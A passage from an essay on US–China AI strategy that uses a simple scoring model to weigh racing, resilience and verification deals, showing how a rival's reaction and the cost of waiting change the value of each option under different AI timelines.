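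Preparation can also alarm a rival. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* argues that when countries can only guess at each other's AI and cyber capabilities, each has a reason to arm quickly for the worst case. Sullivan and Feldman expect China's decision whether to race to depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing and how hard it would be to catch up. A government's policy can therefore change the probabilities used to choose it.

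Suppose a program to extend the lead would add 5 points to the score for resilience in both worlds, but the rival's response would raise the chance of the fast world from 20 to 30 percent. Resilience alone scores 74. Adding the program reduces that to 71, because the higher chance of the fast world lowers the score by 8 points and the program adds only 5. A government that assumed the odds would stay the same would expect a score of 79 and approve the program.

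IFP recommends developing verification methods through the existing talks between the United States and China. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign AI chips on their own. This monitoring would help if the talks failed, but China could see a detailed American map of its data centers as a list of targets.

### How long can a government wait?

Waiting for better evidence helps only if the strategy is still available when the evidence arrives. In the example, perfect information was worth 8 points when the deal scored 50 in the fast world. But waiting leaves the government less time to negotiate and install equipment, which could lower that score. If it falls to 30, the information is worth only 4 points. If it falls to 10, the information is worth nothing, because the deal is then no better than resilience even in the fast world.

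A government can avoid much of this loss by preparing for a deal before it decides whether to sign one, as with Barnett and Scher's Off Switch. Verification equipment takes a year or two to develop, so the work has to begin before the signals become clear.

Kokotajlo's median forecast of late 2028 is about two years away, which is barely enough time to develop the equipment if work begins now. If Erdil's median of 2040 is closer to the truth, equipment developed by 2028 would probably need redesigning for the chips of the 2030s, and the government would have spent some money too early.
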